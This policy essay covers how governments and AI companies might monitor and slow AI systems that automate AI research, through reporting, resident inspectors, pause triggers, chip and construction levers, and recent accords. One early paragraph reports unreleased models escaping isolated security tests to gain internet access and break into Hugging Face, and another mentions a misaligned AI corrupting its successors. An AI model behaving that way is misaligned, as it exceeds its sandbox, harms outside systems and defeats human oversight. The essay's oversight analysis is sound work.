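Jade Leung, chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, worries about "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AI might speed up some government work, but elections, court cases and treaty talks have their own timescales. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures, such as agreements to share power or reforms of slow institutions, are feasible only before an intelligence explosion begins.

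### Seeing the software loop

AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Rules that apply only at release therefore miss the period in which those models do research. Internal systems can also cause harm outside the company. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models that were supposed to be taking security tests in isolation gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents took part, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

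That paper, from September 2026, has 22 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They give policymakers three priorities: find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society to adapt to one. They want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

One proposal for the first priority is that companies report standard figures to governments and independent auditors. Some would cover the return to research, its bottlenecks and the share of the work that AI does. Others would cover who decides to give an AI system more internal work, how people oversee it, and what has gone wrong. Existing reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or do not specify which figures companies must report.

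Reports on training runs and experiments would also show the loop's generation time. A company could report how many weeks pass between finishing a model and using it for research, and how many more weeks it takes to finish the next model. If both numbers fell steadily, regulators would have a warning that a yearly capability score cannot give.

Figures that companies compile themselves need checking. The paper suggests placing auditors inside AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. METR tried something similar during eleven weeks at Anthropic, but the arrangement was voluntary and Anthropic decided what METR could publish. A law could give inspectors access to commercial secrets while keeping them from the public.

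### Slowing the software loop

Ord lists several possible restrictions on AI that improves AI: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, a limit on how much capability may rise in a month, enforced pauses at set capability levels, and bans on particular approaches. Laws, industry standards or company policies could impose them. One reason for pauses is that a fast loop makes each new model a larger jump in capability, so society loses the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. Another is that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

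In the growth models, a pause between generations delays progress a great deal, although growth still accelerates. Suppose each new model must undergo a three-month review before it may do research, so that each round takes six months instead of three. In the earlier example, efficiency would then be 250 times its starting level after two years instead of 2,400 times, and 130,000 times after three years instead of 120 billion. Companies could weaken the review's effect by improving the tools and instructions around an approved model, which takes days.

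A speed limit acts on the gains themselves, so it could stop the acceleration altogether, but it is hard to enforce month by month. Even with more than two years of scores, METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only roughly. A regulator might do better to limit things it can count, such as the computing power AI researchers may use or how many times a year a new model may take over research.

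The September paper also discusses conditions for continuing development, such as adequate monitoring of automated research or consultation outside the company. Data centre operators could prepare ways to pause particular research workloads without shutting down everything else. The paper warns that governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

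More than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI developers have endorsed this kind of preparation in an open letter, which asks the government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter asks for the option to slow down, not for an immediate pause. Fist and Khan think building that option is worthwhile even for people who doubt that the risks are serious, provided it has few downsides if the doubters turn out to be right.

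### Levers on chips, construction and finance

Chips are easier to count than algorithms, and only a few companies can make the best chips. Export controls on chips, memory and lithography machines already hold back China's chip production. But the controls do little to slow a software loop that runs on chips already installed, and they don't slow a loop in the country that imposes them.

Reporting rules can also use computing power as a threshold. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required AI developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The order is now defunct (AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*).

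A fixed threshold of this kind also weakens as software improves. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, after three years a developer can match a run of 10^26 operations with about 4 × 10^24 and not have to report it. In a software intelligence explosion, the threshold could become useless within months. To stay useful, it would have to fall as efficiency rises, and setting it would again require internal figures from the companies.

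Governments can slow construction through permits and grid connections. They can influence investment through lending rules or by making companies disclose the data centre debts they guarantee. These measures suit the slower loops, because investors and builders commit money years before the chips arrive. They are also hard to target at AI research alone. Fist and Khan object that a proposed ban on AI data centres would slow that research but also keep computing power from medicine, industry and other uses.

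A limit on construction would also restrain the software loop if AI researchers cannot replace large experiments, but whether they can is unresolved. If they can, the software loop would continue in existing data centres.

| Loop | Levers | How soon they could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Reporting, inspections, reviews, speed limits, pauses | Days to months if prepared | Hard to verify from outside |
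| Chip technology | Export controls, reporting of computing power | Months to years | Existing chips keep running |
| Chip production | Permits, power connections, rules for factories | Years | Slows other uses of AI too |
| Investment | Disclosure of debt, lending rules | Months, for new spending | Money already committed still buys chips |

The longer reaction time for hardware helps governments only if they keep watching. In Forethought's bumpy scenario, a burst of software progress is followed by a lull before the chip loops speed up. A government could easily mistake the lull for the end of the danger and drop its controls just as the factories were being built.

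### Shifting effort to another loop or a rival

A common objection to slowing one loop is that the effort will go elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues' calibrated condition for explosive growth shows how easily this could happen. Suppose AI could do all of software research, but a rule restricts it to half. The sum in the condition falls by 0.5, and automating another tenth of hardware research would restore it. A rule that covered only AI developers would leave chip designers free to do this.

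The rule would still have gained time, because gains from hardware research take longer to feed back. Some diversion may even be desirable. Fist and Khan want pacing to move people and computing power towards practical applications, better control of AI systems, and defences such as finding and repairing flaws in widely used software. Their plan requires incentives as well as limits, since a company free to choose might spend the money on larger training runs.

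Diversion to a rival is harder to deal with. A developer three months ahead can pause for three months before an equally fast competitor catches up. After that, a longer pause gives the competitor the lead. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, therefore lets a company exceed its own speed limit if it would otherwise fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious" competitor. Every company may believe this of its rivals, so unless an outside judge decides when the exception applies, it will make the speed limit ineffective.

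Fist and Khan propose extending America's lead to give the country more time to manage the risks. A reader of their essay replied that this would presumably mean continuing the research that pacing is supposed to slow. Export controls partly avoid this contradiction because they widen the lead by slowing the rival. But they also give the rival less reason to cooperate, and a pause across borders needs its cooperation. The September paper recommends funding verification research now, so that each side could check that the other had stopped.

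### Who gains power in each type of explosion

A software explosion favours whoever already has the best model and enough chips to run it. It doesn't require suppliers to agree or new factories to open, so one company, most likely in the United States, could pull far ahead. The table shows the example with three-month rounds and a rival that is always six months behind.

| Months since the start | Leader's efficiency as a multiple of the rival's |
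|---|---|
| 12 | 4 |
| 18 | 7 |
| 24 | 29 |
| 30 | about 460 |

Without acceleration, the multiple would stay at 2.5. The example assumes the rival learns nothing from the leader. Published research, departing employees or theft would narrow the gap. This is one reason Forethought wants companies to be able to keep out even a well-resourced state before they let AI accelerate their research.

The company's own government might not share in this power. If officials and the public had only the released models, a developer could have months or years of progress to itself. The September paper adds that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who feared this might act first. Automating government work would also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs to seize power.

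When the chip technology loop drives growth, the gains pass through chip designers, TSMC, the memory makers and ASML. These firms sell to several developers, so better chips tend to reach rivals at about the same time, unless a supplier or a government favours one of them. The suppliers' home countries, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, would each control something the others could not quickly replace, and could demand a say in how developers used it.

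An explosion driven by chip production would favour China and the Gulf states. It would also be the slowest and most visible kind, leaving time for alliances, sanctions and bargaining.

Expectations about which loop will dominate therefore affect who wants an agreement. The United States would give up the most under limits on software research now, while China would give up more under later limits on industrial expansion. A treaty covering both might appeal to each side more than two separate ones, though it would take longer to negotiate. Forethought also sees the location of data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain as a way to prevent extreme concentration of power, but changing where they are located takes years.

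### One threshold or a set of indicators

Measures prepared in advance need a trigger. The simplest is a single capability threshold, such as AI that does 90% of software research. It is easy to understand, companies can plan for it, and regulators can enforce it without settling a dispute about economics. Fist and Khan add that a concrete threshold can win support from people who expect an explosion and people who don't, because the second group loses little by accepting a limit they think AI will never reach.

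Under the calibrated condition, such a threshold can produce both false alarms and misses. If AI does 90% of software research and nothing else, the trigger fires, but the sum is 0.9 and growth does not become explosive. In the earlier example where the sum reaches 1.08, growth becomes explosive, but the trigger does not fire because AI does only half of software research.

A set of indicators could cover several loops at once: automation shares in software and chip research, the pace of progress, generation times, and spending on chips. Such a set would fit the models better, but a company that wants to continue could dispute each figure. METR's own estimates of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Companies also choose some of the definitions, such as when an AI system "leads" a piece of research, and could change them to stay below a limit.

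Policymakers must also decide how many indicators have to agree before a pause is triggered. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year and a 70% chance of catching a real acceleration, and their errors are independent. A rule that lets any one of them trigger a pause catches almost every acceleration but also produces a false alarm in 41% of years. Requiring at least three to agree cuts false alarms to below 1% of years but misses 16% of real accelerations. In practice the errors would be correlated, so a second or third indicator would help less than this example suggests.

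Forethought combines the two designs. It treats AI as very dangerous if it triples the 2020–2023 pace of software progress, and asks companies to pause at either of two earlier signs unless strong protections are in place. The first sign is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. The second is an AI passing a test of research tasks, chosen so that an AI that fails almost certainly could not triple the pace. The test is meant to catch a jump too sudden to show up in a measure of past progress.

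The 18-month window protects against flukes, but it delays the warning. Suppose progress accelerates continuously with λ exceeding β by 0.39, as in the earlier forecast, and training requirements normally halve every year. By the time three years of progress have occurred within 18 months, the pace is already about 3.1 times normal, past the threefold pace the sign was meant to warn of. Forethought also allows a shorter test, one year of progress in six months, when AI is very likely the cause. In the same example, this test is met when the pace is 2.3 times normal, four to five months before it reaches three times normal.

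Anthropic may already have met the shorter test. Cotra's estimate implies that Anthropic's algorithms now improve two to three times as fast as before, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. However, neither Cotra nor METR used Forethought's baseline.

The weaknesses of the two designs matter less if each design triggers a different response. A simple threshold, set low, could trigger an inspection and a short pause, since a false alarm would then do little harm. The inspectors could use the wider set of indicators to decide whether research may continue. Companies would still dispute the figures, but they would do so during the pause instead of before it.

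### Company safety frameworks

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) helped establish the idea that a developer should state in advance what level of capability it can handle safely and when it would have to stop. Even then, METR expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough. By 2025, the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all named AI that improves AI as a risk, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025).

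Anthropic and OpenAI set very different thresholds. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets its most serious level at a fully automated research process. One sign of this would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a speedup of about 1.9 times, is almost at Anthropic's threshold but far below a fivefold one. A rule that applied to both companies would have to choose between these thresholds.

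Anthropic's threshold measures the pace of progress directly, so it cannot be met unless progress accelerates. But the company can be sure it has been met only after the faster progress has happened. Anthropic also makes the first judgement about whether it has been met, and METR has already questioned that judgement. A chip company could automate its own research without triggering any of these thresholds.

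### The White House accord

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

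The companies have since agreed dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and publish a roadmap for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

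The accord does well on speed. Four months from signature to minimum standards is little more than one round of the software loop and a third of the time SB 53 took. The controls also apply during training, so they can cover models that a company has not released.

The accord does less well on content. The risks Mascellino lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems. The list does not include how fast AI improves AI. The accord also sets no common trigger for a pause. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline and still have no audit result by the summer. The roadmaps due on 31 December could partly fill these gaps if they included figures on research automation and a date for the first audit.

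The US government has also written a framework for reviewing frontier models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups ask the White House to publish it so that Congress can use it when drafting laws. Legislators cannot prepare a trigger around a review process they have not seen, though secrecy may protect sensitive tests.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

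Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has made self-improving AI the centre of a proposed international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for this Manchester Compact:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
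- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three guardrails would support most of the software levers, especially reporting and inspection. The announcement sets no limit on the pace of progress and no trigger for a pause, so the guardrails would reveal an explosion but not stop it. It covers chips only indirectly, but the G20 includes the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, so it is a better forum for addressing the chip loops than any group of AI companies.

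Timing is the larger difficulty. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and the leaders' summit is that November, a year after the announcement. Burnham said waiting until then would be too slow, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Yet Britain plans to prioritise international agreement over a domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If work on that law began only after the summit and took as long as SB 53 did, the law would arrive in late 2028.

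Even routine oversight can be slow. In September, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request to meet the AI Security Institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

The institute can act sooner than the G20. It plans to publish details of new international standards before the group next meets, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluations. If the standards specified which figures companies should report about automated research, developers could begin reporting them in early 2027, while governments were still negotiating the rest.
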